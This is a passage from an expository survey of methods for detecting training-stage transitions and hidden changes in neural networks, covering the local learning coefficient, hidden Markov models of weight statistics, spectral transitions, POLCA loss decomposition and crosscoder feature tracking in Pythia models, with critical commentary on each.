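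Averaging over tokens can hide a change as well. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, through fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers. The divergence grew steadily but became concentrated in a small set of tokens, while most predictions stayed almost the same. Tracking the most-changed 1% or 5% of tokens would show this better than tracking the mean. However, the study measured all the checkpoints on texts written by the final model, and these don't exist until training ends.

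Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between models with different seeds also varied by type of word. The models came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they were less alike after training than before.

### Word counts in a small transformer

A different approach summarises the generated text with a few statistics. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it for about 600 steps with each of five random seeds and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

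They then divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean, is therefore 1 for a Poisson distribution and lower for more regular counts.

Early in training, the index was near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for incorrect ones. By the end, this had reversed. Hong and Hong place the transition at steps 230 to 250, where the index and the divergence from a Poisson distribution both bend sharply, although the ordinary loss curves are smooth. The variety of incorrect words peaked at about step 250, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in the same period.

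The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because fixed windows would produce it anyway. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so its index is 1 − p. The index for incorrect words is p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even though only the share of correct words has changed. The two indices also aren't separate evidence, because the counts of correct and incorrect words always add up to 21 and therefore have the same variance, whether or not the words are independent. The divergence from a Poisson distribution depends on p in a similar way.

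At the kink, the index for correct words briefly returned towards 1. A temporary fall in p or a clustering of correct words could explain this, but a steady rise in p could not. Plotting the index against 1 − p would separate these possibilities. The growth in word length is better evidence that something changed, since it doesn't depend on the windows, but growth can follow an S-shaped curve without any abrupt change.

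Hong and Hong stress that their transition is visible on a linear time axis, whereas earlier studies of sudden abilities in large models used logarithmic axes. Those studies mostly varied model size or training compute rather than training time, so the axes show different control parameters. A linear axis also works here because the run is so short. A change that takes 20 steps is easy to see in a run of 600, but it would fall between two checkpoints in Pythia's run of 143,000. Hong and Hong leave a finite-size analysis to future work, and without one we can't tell from their result whether the change is a transition or a crossover.

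The method also requires choosing a metric. Someone had to choose words as the unit, use the training vocabulary to define a correct word, and set the window size at 21 words. These choices make sense for a model that is learning to spell, and they make the formation of words easy to detect. If the unit were line breaks or speaker names instead, the same run might show its sharpest change at a different step.

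## Can weights and the shape of the loss landscape divide training into stages?

Researchers can compare a model's weights without choosing the prompts or texts they would need to compare its outputs. Some use weight comparisons to divide a whole training run into stages instead of looking for isolated peaks. Others measure the shape of the loss around each checkpoint, which requires data, though ordinary training data is enough.

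### A hidden Markov model of training

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics. (This is Michael Hu, not the Hu of the Ising study.) Six describe the individual weights: their mean, median and variance, their L1 and L2 norms, which measure overall size, and the ratio of L1 to L2, which is low when a few large weights dominate. Three give the mean, median and variance of the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The other five describe whole weight matrices. One of these, for example, measures the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. Most of the 14 statistics stay the same if two neurons in a layer swap places, which avoids one problem with comparing raw weights.

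The statistics have different scales, so Hu and colleagues standardised each one within each run by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that every checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own bell-curve distribution over the 14 statistics, and a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other between checkpoints. The fitting algorithm searches for the distributions and probabilities that best explain the observed sequences, without using losses, accuracies or stage labels.

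Somebody still has to decide how many states to allow, because extra states generally improve the fit. Hu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where L is the probability of the data under the model, k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower value is better, so an extra state has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters. They trained each network with 40 random seeds, held back a fifth of the runs, and chose the number of states with the lowest BIC on those. They drew the result as a map, with an arrow between two states if at least one run moved from one to the other.

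### Runs that fork and runs that don't

They repeated Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiment on modular addition and obtained six states. Every run starts in state 1, where it memorises the training examples, and reaches a low loss in state 3. Some runs go there directly, while others pass through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. The fastest runs generalise thousands of epochs before the slowest. The paths differ mainly in how far the L2 norm falls when a run leaves state 1. It falls by 1.68 standard deviations on the way to state 3, 0.59 on the way to state 2 and 2.08 on the way to state 5.

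The share of a run spent in each state almost perfectly predicts when the run generalises (R² = 0.977, where 1 is perfect). A run that generalises late has necessarily spent longer in the earlier states, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting.

In image classification, forty runs of the standard network ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of labelled pictures, all passed through the same five states in the same order. Both norms grew at every boundary. Hu and colleagues describe these runs as smooth and insensitive to the seed. A model with discrete states can only represent steady growth as a series of steps, so the boundaries are poor evidence of five real stages. The number of states also depends on the statistics used, since the same criterion gave ten with the L2 norm alone.

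A fork is better evidence than a boundary because a drift shared by all runs can't produce a fork, although continuous variation between runs might. Hu and colleagues also showed that changing how a network is trained can add or remove forks. When they removed two standard stabilising features, batch normalisation and residual connections, from ResNet18, its map forked at the start. Runs that took one branch reached the accuracy threshold after about 3,530 steps on average, and runs that took the other needed about 7,260. When they added layer normalisation to the modular addition network and used fewer examples per step, it learned about 30 times faster and its map became a single line of three states. The network memorised in one of these states and generalised in another, so a boundary on an unforked map can still be meaningful.

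The case closest to an unexpected discovery involved MultiBERTs, a public set of language models that differ only in their random seeds. Five of them have published training histories. Early in training, the average weight moved in one direction in two of these runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, before all five reached about the same value. The loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run, so it did not reveal the difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference may be related to later behaviour, such as gender bias, but they did not test this, and the difference remained unexplained.

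Monitoring a large model this way would be difficult. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that training many copies may be infeasible. Standardisation also uses the mean and spread of up to 1,000 checkpoints, so it works best after a run has finished.

### How much freedom do the weights have?

The norm of a weight matrix shows how large the weights are, but not whether the predictions depend on them. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this dependence. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter values can produce the same predictions.

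Suppose that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to change the weights at little cost. The following examples have two weights, a and b:

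| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume remaining when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 50% |
| a² (b has no effect) | 1/2 | 71% |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | 1/2 | 71% |
| a⁴ (b has no effect) | 1/4 | 84% |

Each weight contributes 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises with its square, 1/4 if the loss rises with its fourth power, and nothing if it doesn't affect the loss. A network with d weights therefore has an LLC of d/2 if the loss rises with the square of each one.

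The LLC does not measure steepness. If the loss is 100a² + b², the region of low loss is a narrow ellipse instead of a disc, but its area still halves when ε halves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the LLC also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables near the minimum, unlike the L2 norm.

Researchers treat the LLC as a measure of complexity because a higher value means that the data constrain more of the weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it can differ between models with similar training losses. It might therefore help detect changes that don't show up in scores.

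### Why complexity might rise in jumps

In Bayesian learning, which updates a probability distribution over weights, the sudden jumps from simple to complex solutions come from a trade-off between the loss and the LLC. The probability of a region of weights depends on its free energy, F. Leaving out smaller terms, this is

F = nℓ + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the average loss at the region's minimum. Regions with lower free energy are more probable, in proportion to exp(−F).

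Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 607, so the simple solution is far more probable. With 2,000 examples, they are about 1,076 and 1,028, so the complex solution is far more probable. The free energies are equal at about 1,460 examples, and a difference of only 50 examples in either direction makes one solution more than 70 times as probable as the other. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable, which is why *Patterning* (2026) describes the LLC as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss.

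Hoogland and colleagues based their method on this picture. If training also moves between solutions of different complexity, the LLC should change during each move and level off between moves, so the points where it levels off can serve as boundaries between stages. They present the connection as an analogy, because ordinary training follows a single set of weights and doesn't update a probability distribution.

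### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator, introduced by Lau and colleagues, instead measures how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around a checkpoint w*:

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*)).

Here E is an average over weight settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβℓ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²). Raising the inverse temperature β concentrates the samples on weights with lower loss, and raising the localisation strength γ concentrates them nearer the checkpoint w*.

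The sampling starts from the checkpoint. At each step, the algorithm estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. It records the loss along the way. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 such chains of 200 steps for every checkpoint of their language model, which took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics card. They used the same random noise at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother.

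A single weight with loss ½μw² shows why the formula works. Without localisation, its sampled values follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any steepness μ, because a steeper loss keeps the weight closer to the minimum. For a loss proportional to w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4.

The definition applies only at a local minimum, and checkpoints taken during training are rarely at one. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows how the estimate can go wrong at other points. Suppose the loss is ½(w − b)² and the checkpoint is at w = 0, a distance b from the minimum. Without localisation, the paper's formula gives an estimate of ½ − ½nβb², while the true coefficient at the minimum is ½. The estimate becomes negative once b exceeds 1/√(nβ),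 because the sampled weights then have a lower average loss than the checkpoint.

Hoogland and colleagues found that strong enough localisation kept their estimates stable throughout training. They call it surprising that the procedure works far from a minimum and leave the explanation to future work. An estimate from the middle of training is therefore an empirical measurement that resembles the LLC but lacks the theory's guarantee.

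### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues studied two small transformers. The larger was a language model with two layers of attention, and the smaller learned in-context linear regression. In that task, each input contains examples generated by a random linear rule, and the model has to predict the next value.

They smoothed each LLC curve, calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or reached a minimum close to zero. The division is automatic once someone has made the choices that they list as affecting the result: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance for "close to zero".

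A boundary at a true peak or trough falls at the same step whether time is measured in steps or logarithmically, but a boundary at a pause in a continuing rise or fall may not. The slope in logarithmic time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number, so a zero slope stays zero but a small slope can become large. A slope of 0.001 per step becomes 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so the same slow drift can count as a plateau early in training but not later.

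The procedure gave five stages for each model:

| Stage | Training steps | Change that the researchers matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come to resemble bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common n-grams and uses token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | None found |
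| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Performance worsens on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues and more weights collapse |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | None found |

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one and supply information that induction heads need.

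### Matching the stages afterwards

The LLC curve gave the stage boundaries but not the descriptions in the table. For those, Hoogland and colleagues used metrics designed for each task, several of them from earlier research on induction heads.

For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with how often each token follows another in the training data. The two were most similar near the end of the stage, when the model was only 0.3 nats above the best score that bigram frequencies allow. For LM2, they deleted the positional embedding, which gives the model each token's place in the text. This had almost no effect on the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, but raised it after that. They also compared the loss on the last tokens of 1,000 common n-grams with the loss on ordinary text. For LM3 and LM4, they measured how strongly each attention head attended to the previous token or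 to an earlier copy of the current one.

The positional embedding matches the stages most clearly, because its effect begins at a boundary. The development of induction heads matches them less clearly. The heads involved start to exchange information in LM2, before the outputs or attention patterns change measurably, and the previous-token scores rise during both LM3 and LM4. With several metrics and broad stages, some agreement would occur by chance, so it would help to know how well randomly placed boundaries match the same metrics.

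Repeating the training with other seeds gave better evidence for the stages. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs of the language model, and LR1 to LR5 in all five runs of the regression model. LM5 split into further stages in three of the five language model runs, but the estimates are noisy that late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the split.

They found no significant change to match LM5 or LR5. This could mean that nothing important happened, or that something important happened that none of their metrics covered. The LLC can't distinguish these possibilities, since it is a single number for the whole network.

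Another gap in the explanation is why the LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. In the Bayesian transitions that motivated the method, the LLC rises as the loss falls. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical account is still an open problem.

The findings on LR3 and LR4 are nevertheless the most useful for someone looking for unexpected changes. During these stages, the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs of unusual size. Many of the weights in its last normalisation layer also fell to zero, so it computed its output from only a few of the available dimensions. A developer who followed the ordinary loss would have seen only improvement, while the falling LLC would have given them a reason to investigate. Finding the problem still required a test on unusual inputs.

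### What curvature missed

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes curvature in every direction. It is more familiar than the LLC, so Hoogland and colleagues tracked its trace (the sum of the curvatures) and its largest eigenvalues in the regression model. These statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries. Two are clearly visible in the loss, so the Hessian statistics did not reveal at least one of those.

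Curvature and the LLC sometimes moved in opposite directions. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000, curvature rose again. Hoogland and colleagues attribute the difference to a few very steep directions, which dominate the Hessian statistics and hide changes in the many flatter ones.

However, the LLC defined the boundaries in this comparison. The only independent evidence for the two boundaries that don't appear in the loss is the matched changes in structure and behaviour, so a method that misses these boundaries has not necessarily failed.

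### One attention head at a time

An estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for the whole network doesn't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the full training data.

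They applied these to the two-layer language model from the earlier study. When they clustered the individual heads' curves with a standard algorithm, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had worked out separately. For example, induction heads had similar curves to each other, and so did heads that had memorised n-grams. At the end of training, second-layer heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more sequences, while those with lower coefficients followed simple rules such as matching brackets.

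The two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the general training data. On code, one had a clearly higher coefficient, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head and checking which predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters when they disabled the head with the higher coefficient.

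Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described. They computed it on text generated by a one-layer transformer, because such a model can learn only simple token patterns. From LM3 onwards, certain first-layer heads carried less information about these patterns, though they still appeared to help predict token sequences. The researchers suspected that the heads had begun to support the second layer, and tested this by blocking the information passing from them to a second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, this blocking raised the loss on nested brackets but hardly changed it on simple ones.

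This is stronger evidence than matching stages to known events, since the measurement led to a hypothesis that separate experiments supported. But the search was not blind, because Wang and colleagues had already reasoned that learning complex patterns might displace simple ones, and they chose the one-layer model's text to look for that.

They also can't guarantee that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but they believe the order is right, meaning that a head with a higher estimate also has a higher true coefficient.

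### Does the estimate hold up in larger models?

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) later applied the estimator to much larger networks, Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It used a version of the sampling algorithm that adapts the step size to each weight. It is harder to establish what the estimates measure in these models, because few of their mechanisms are understood well enough to check the estimates against.

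Ji and colleagues provided such a check for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They chose a task with known rules, predicting the right closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. They identified a circuit of 26 components using only interventions, with no measurements of the loss landscape. They then compared the circuit with the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at all 154 public checkpoints.

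They found that the standard sampling method, under its usual settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the method was no longer sampling near the checkpoint. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected little except the localisation term.

Ji and colleagues instead made small random changes to one component at a time and kept only those that left the predictions almost unchanged. Curvature explained nearly all of the effect of these changes on the loss. For the smaller changes, a quadratic approximation typically predicted the average loss to within 0.04%. Directions in which the loss rises with the fourth power, which in theory give the LLC an advantage over the Hessian, had little effect.

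For a purely quadratic loss, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where the μᵢ are the curvatures in different directions and s = nβ/γ combines the temperature and localisation settings. A direction much steeper than 1/s adds almost 1/2, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing, so the estimate counts steep directions. In the Pythia model, the curvatures showed no gap between steep and flat. Raising s from 10⁴ to 10⁶ increased the count about 16-fold, and it was still growing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the settings and doesn't approach a fixed value in this range.

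This formula may also explain why the Hessian statistics missed boundaries in the regression model. A very steep direction can dominate the trace, but it adds at most 1/2 to the count. If this explanation is right, the LLC succeeded there because it counts directions instead of adding up their curvatures, and not necessarily because it detects unusual kinds of flatness.

The comparison with the bracket circuit gave mixed results. Ji and colleagues measured a component's importance by removing its output and recording how much the predictions changed. Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints correlated with changes in its importance at 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. Replacing each component's change in importance with the typical change across the model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50.

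The count of steep directions was more specific to each component. Changes in the count correlated with changes in importance at 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it grows by strengthening directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't increase the count. A detector based on the count could therefore miss much of the circuit's growth.

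Estimates from the standard sampling method tracked the point at which the model learned the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (correlation 0.46), while none of the strictly local measurements did. So the sampling estimates may still be a practical signal of change, even if they don't measure the quantity that the theory defines.

These results come from one model and mostly from artificial strings. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the components' importance fairly well for these strings (correlation 0.64), but much less well for brackets in natural text (0.16).

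### Eigenvalues that separate from the noise

The spectrum of a weight matrix offers another way to detect change without test data. The weights are random at the start of training. For a large random matrix W, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ fill a continuous band whose edges have a known formula. If training adds a strong enough pattern, one eigenvalue leaves the band, and its eigenvector begins to align with the pattern. This is a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, which is a true singularity in the limit of infinitely large matrices.

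In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues derive when this happens in a simple linear network. The network, called the student, learns to imitate a teacher matrix W* that contains a single pattern. With unlimited data, each training step gives

W′ = (1 − ε)W + εW*,

where ε is the step size. The random part shrinks while the pattern grows, and the eigenvalue leaves the band at step

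t_c = −ln(1 + r^(1/4) σ) / ln(1 − ε),

where r is the ratio of the matrix's height to its width and σ sets the size of the initial random weights. With r = 0.5, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about step 61.

The loss falls smoothly through the transition at step 61, because the difference between student and teacher shrinks by 1% at every step. By then, the loss is about 29% of its initial value. The transition marks the point at which the pattern becomes distinguishable from the remaining noise in the spectrum. This is useful for showing that the network has learned something specific, but it isn't evidence that learning sped up or began to work differently.

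The derivation over many steps covers only the linear network. For nonlinear networks, Park and colleagues derive the effect of the first training step and rely on simulations after that. They report that similar alignment appears in deep networks trained on real data, including photographs of faces, and the regions of good and bad training resemble those in the simple model. In those experiments they varied the step size and the initial weights, so the results help a developer choose settings but don't divide a single run into stages.

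*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also compares whole runs. It tracked 1,600 eigenvalues from 100 small networks under each of three combinations of settings. With one, the eigenvalues moved towards those of the teacher. With another, random fluctuations spread them further and further apart. With the third, they moved slowly and never converged.

The random band is useful for monitoring a single run mainly because it provides a null model. Theory predicts where the largest eigenvalue of a matrix should be if the matrix contains only noise. The null model works best early in training, before learning has changed the band itself. After that, the band's original edge no longer shows which eigenvalues are new.

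## Can changes hidden by averages be found in single examples and learned features?

A loss curve averages over examples, and most measurements of weights summarise a whole network or component. Both can change smoothly while what they summarise changes abruptly.

### How sharp drops add up to a smooth curve

Suppose that the training data consist of 100 equal groups of examples, and that each group depends on a different skill. At training step t, the loss on group k is

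1 / (1 + exp((t − 100k)/50)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, falling here from 1 to 0. The first group's loss passes 0.5 at step 100, the second's at step 200 and the last group's at step 10,000. Each group's loss takes only about 220 steps to fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

Except near the two ends, the average loss over all the groups falls in an almost straight line, by 0.0001 per step, and this rate varies by only about 0.2%. At its steepest, a single group's loss falls 50 times as fast. If all the groups learned their skills at the same step, the average would drop as sharply as each group's loss does. An abrupt change therefore shows up in an average only when it affects a large share of the examples at once.

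The loss would also fall in a straight line if every group improved slowly, so a smooth loss curve isn't evidence of hidden drops. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that such drops are common and can be found by dividing up the loss.

The obvious way to split the average loss is by example, as Olsson and colleagues did when they recorded the loss on 10,000 separate tokens. But one example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, in which case its loss curve is also a smooth sum. Two unrelated skills may also appear at the same time, so grouping examples by their loss curves would put both skills in one group. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each example's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

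### POLCA step by step

Their method is called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, or POLCA. It works as follows:

1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian), ignoring directions found earlier. Add it to the list.
2. For every example and every direction, calculate how much of the change in that example's loss came from movement along that direction.
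3. Add up these changes from the start of training. The result is a "projected loss" curve for each example and direction.
4. Discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over the whole run, because they probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, discard the examples whose projected loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves, one direction at a time.

The main part of step 2 is a product. If b is the direction, the change in the loss on example x is approximately

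(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b).

For instance, suppose the weights move by 0.02 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and by 0.03 along another, where the slope is +2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.06 and the second raises it by 0.06, so the example's ordinary loss stays the same and hides both changes. POLCA also includes a correction for curvature, but leaving it out made little difference.

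Kangaslahti and colleagues then need a rule for what counts as a breakthrough. For a curve f, they find the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is where the curve bends upwards most sharply over a window Δ. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these steps, taken over its members, is later than a threshold τ, chosen so that the ordinary loss is flat after it.

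This definition can count clusters of curves that show no breakthrough. Every curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, and the rule doesn't require that bend to be sharp. In a cluster of level, noisy curves, the sharpest bends would be scattered over the whole run, so their average time would usually fall after τ and the cluster would count. A smaller problem is that the paper describes t as the start of a breakthrough, but for a falling loss the formula as written picks the end of the drop.

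### Recovering the carried digit

The first test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed its loss on the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 sums. How hard an output digit is to predict depends on its position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones) and on whether the model has to carry a 1 into it.

Clustering digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered their positions, because the model learns different positions at different times, but it did not recover carrying. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits involved a carry. That is close to chance, since 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry in random sums. POLCA, with 50 directions, gave a cluster in which 97% of the digits involved a carry.

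| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change due to individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss change along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Random directions did nearly as well as POLCA at isolating carries, so most of the gain on that measure came from simply dividing the loss, and perhaps from having many directions to search for a good cluster. But they produced very few hidden breakthroughs. This suggests that the steeply curved directions matter for finding late changes, and that not just any set of curves meets the definition of a breakthrough, even though it is loose.

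The search relied partly on prior knowledge. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and the type of direction because they worked best on the arithmetic task, where the researchers already knew about carrying. The result shows that POLCA can separate a known skill that is not visible in the loss curves.

### Grammatical clusters in English

For the second test, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They removed four directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe, meaning that one or two parts of speech at some position accounted for 70% of its members.

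One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Both had smooth ordinary loss curves. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the ordinary curves instead, they found only one simple skill, continuing a noun that the tokenizer had split into pieces, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

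They refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. They don't report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple label, so 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret. The labels also cover only grammar. A cluster of factual questions about one country, for example, would have gone unlabelled, and the unlabelled clusters could be the interesting ones for someone looking for unexpected changes.

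POLCA doesn't require users to name a skill in advance, but they must choose the number and kind of directions, the spacing of checkpoints, the minimum cluster size, Δ and τ. It is mainly suited to analysis after training, because steps 4 and 5 use each curve's whole history and the directions come from checkpoints throughout the run. A developer could repeat the analysis during training, but the directions and clusters might change each time. The arithmetic test used curves with a point at least every 20 steps, and the English test used curves with a point every 200 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that such frequent checkpoints and the Hessian calculations may require too many computing resources for large models.

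### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A model can also be divided into features. Language models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each token's activations from only a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

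Training a separate autoencoder on every checkpoint would give separate dictionaries, and it would be hard to tell which feature in one corresponds to which in the next. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all of them. It takes the activations that every checkpoint computes for a token x, combines them into one shared list of feature strengths fᵢ(x), and then rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint c separately:

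a_c(x) ≈ b_c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,c.

Here b_c is a constant and dᵢ,c is feature i's direction at checkpoint c. Training penalises the use of a feature at checkpoints where it doesn't help, so dᵢ,c shrinks to almost nothing there. The length of dᵢ,c, called the decoder norm, therefore shows how the feature's strength changes across checkpoints.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000, and studied a middle layer of each model. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

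Some features were already present in the untrained network, because even random weights respond differently to different tokens. These weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. By then, the models had mostly finished learning how common each word and each pair of neighbouring words is, and Ge and colleagues interpret the change as a transition from learning statistics to learning features.

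The timing of the change is approximate because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. The change also happens while Pythia's learning rate is still rising. But two other Pythia seeds and a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford showed the same pattern, so the change is not specific to one run.

After step 1,000, some features reached full strength abruptly and others grew gradually. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated patterns mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features whose complexity was rated by a language model).

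Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so these features lasted almost until the end of training.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared only two or three Pythia checkpoints at a time. It reports that features kept developing from detectors of specific word pieces into detectors of broader grammatical groups after accuracy had stopped improving.

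### Do the features affect what the model does?

A feature could develop in a clear pattern during training and still not affect the model's answers. Ge and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task, with 1,000 examples of each. In one, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with a distant subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". To estimate each feature's contribution, they measured how much its strength changed between a correct sentence and an altered one, then multiplied that change by the slope of the model's score with respect to the feature's strength. They checked the estimates by deleting either the highest-ranked features or everything else.

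For subject–verb agreement, a few tens of features were enough to destroy or restore performance at checkpoints throughout training, while deleting random features had much less effect. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase ("near the desk"). The largest contributor alternated among three features of the phrase, so how the model did the task was still changing.

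The result was weaker for a task in which the model must work out who received something. Deleting the top features damaged performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

These tests show that the features affect the model's performance at a given checkpoint, but not that a feature's appearance during training caused performance to improve, since nobody prevented a feature from forming and measured the effect. The tasks were also chosen in advance, although the dictionary was not built for them.

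### Features that the dictionary invents

A feature's sudden appearance can come from the dictionary instead of the model. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed for only part of training and appeared abruptly, with each new one replacing the last. At almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one feature represented the concept, and larger dictionaries contained more such features, because the crosscoder had split one developing concept into several entries. Ge and colleagues think the concept's pattern of activity had changed slightly over time, so the model may have changed, but much less than the two dramatic reorganisations the plot suggests. They describe such splitting as rare and mostly confined to features that are active very often.

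Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two other ways in which crosscoders make an old concept look new. They compared the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In complete shrinkage, a feature is present but weak in the base model, and the penalty reduces its length there to zero. In latent decoupling, the base model has the concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it from other features. For example, it might represent refusal with one feature in the chat model and with a combination of "apology" and "inability" in the base model.

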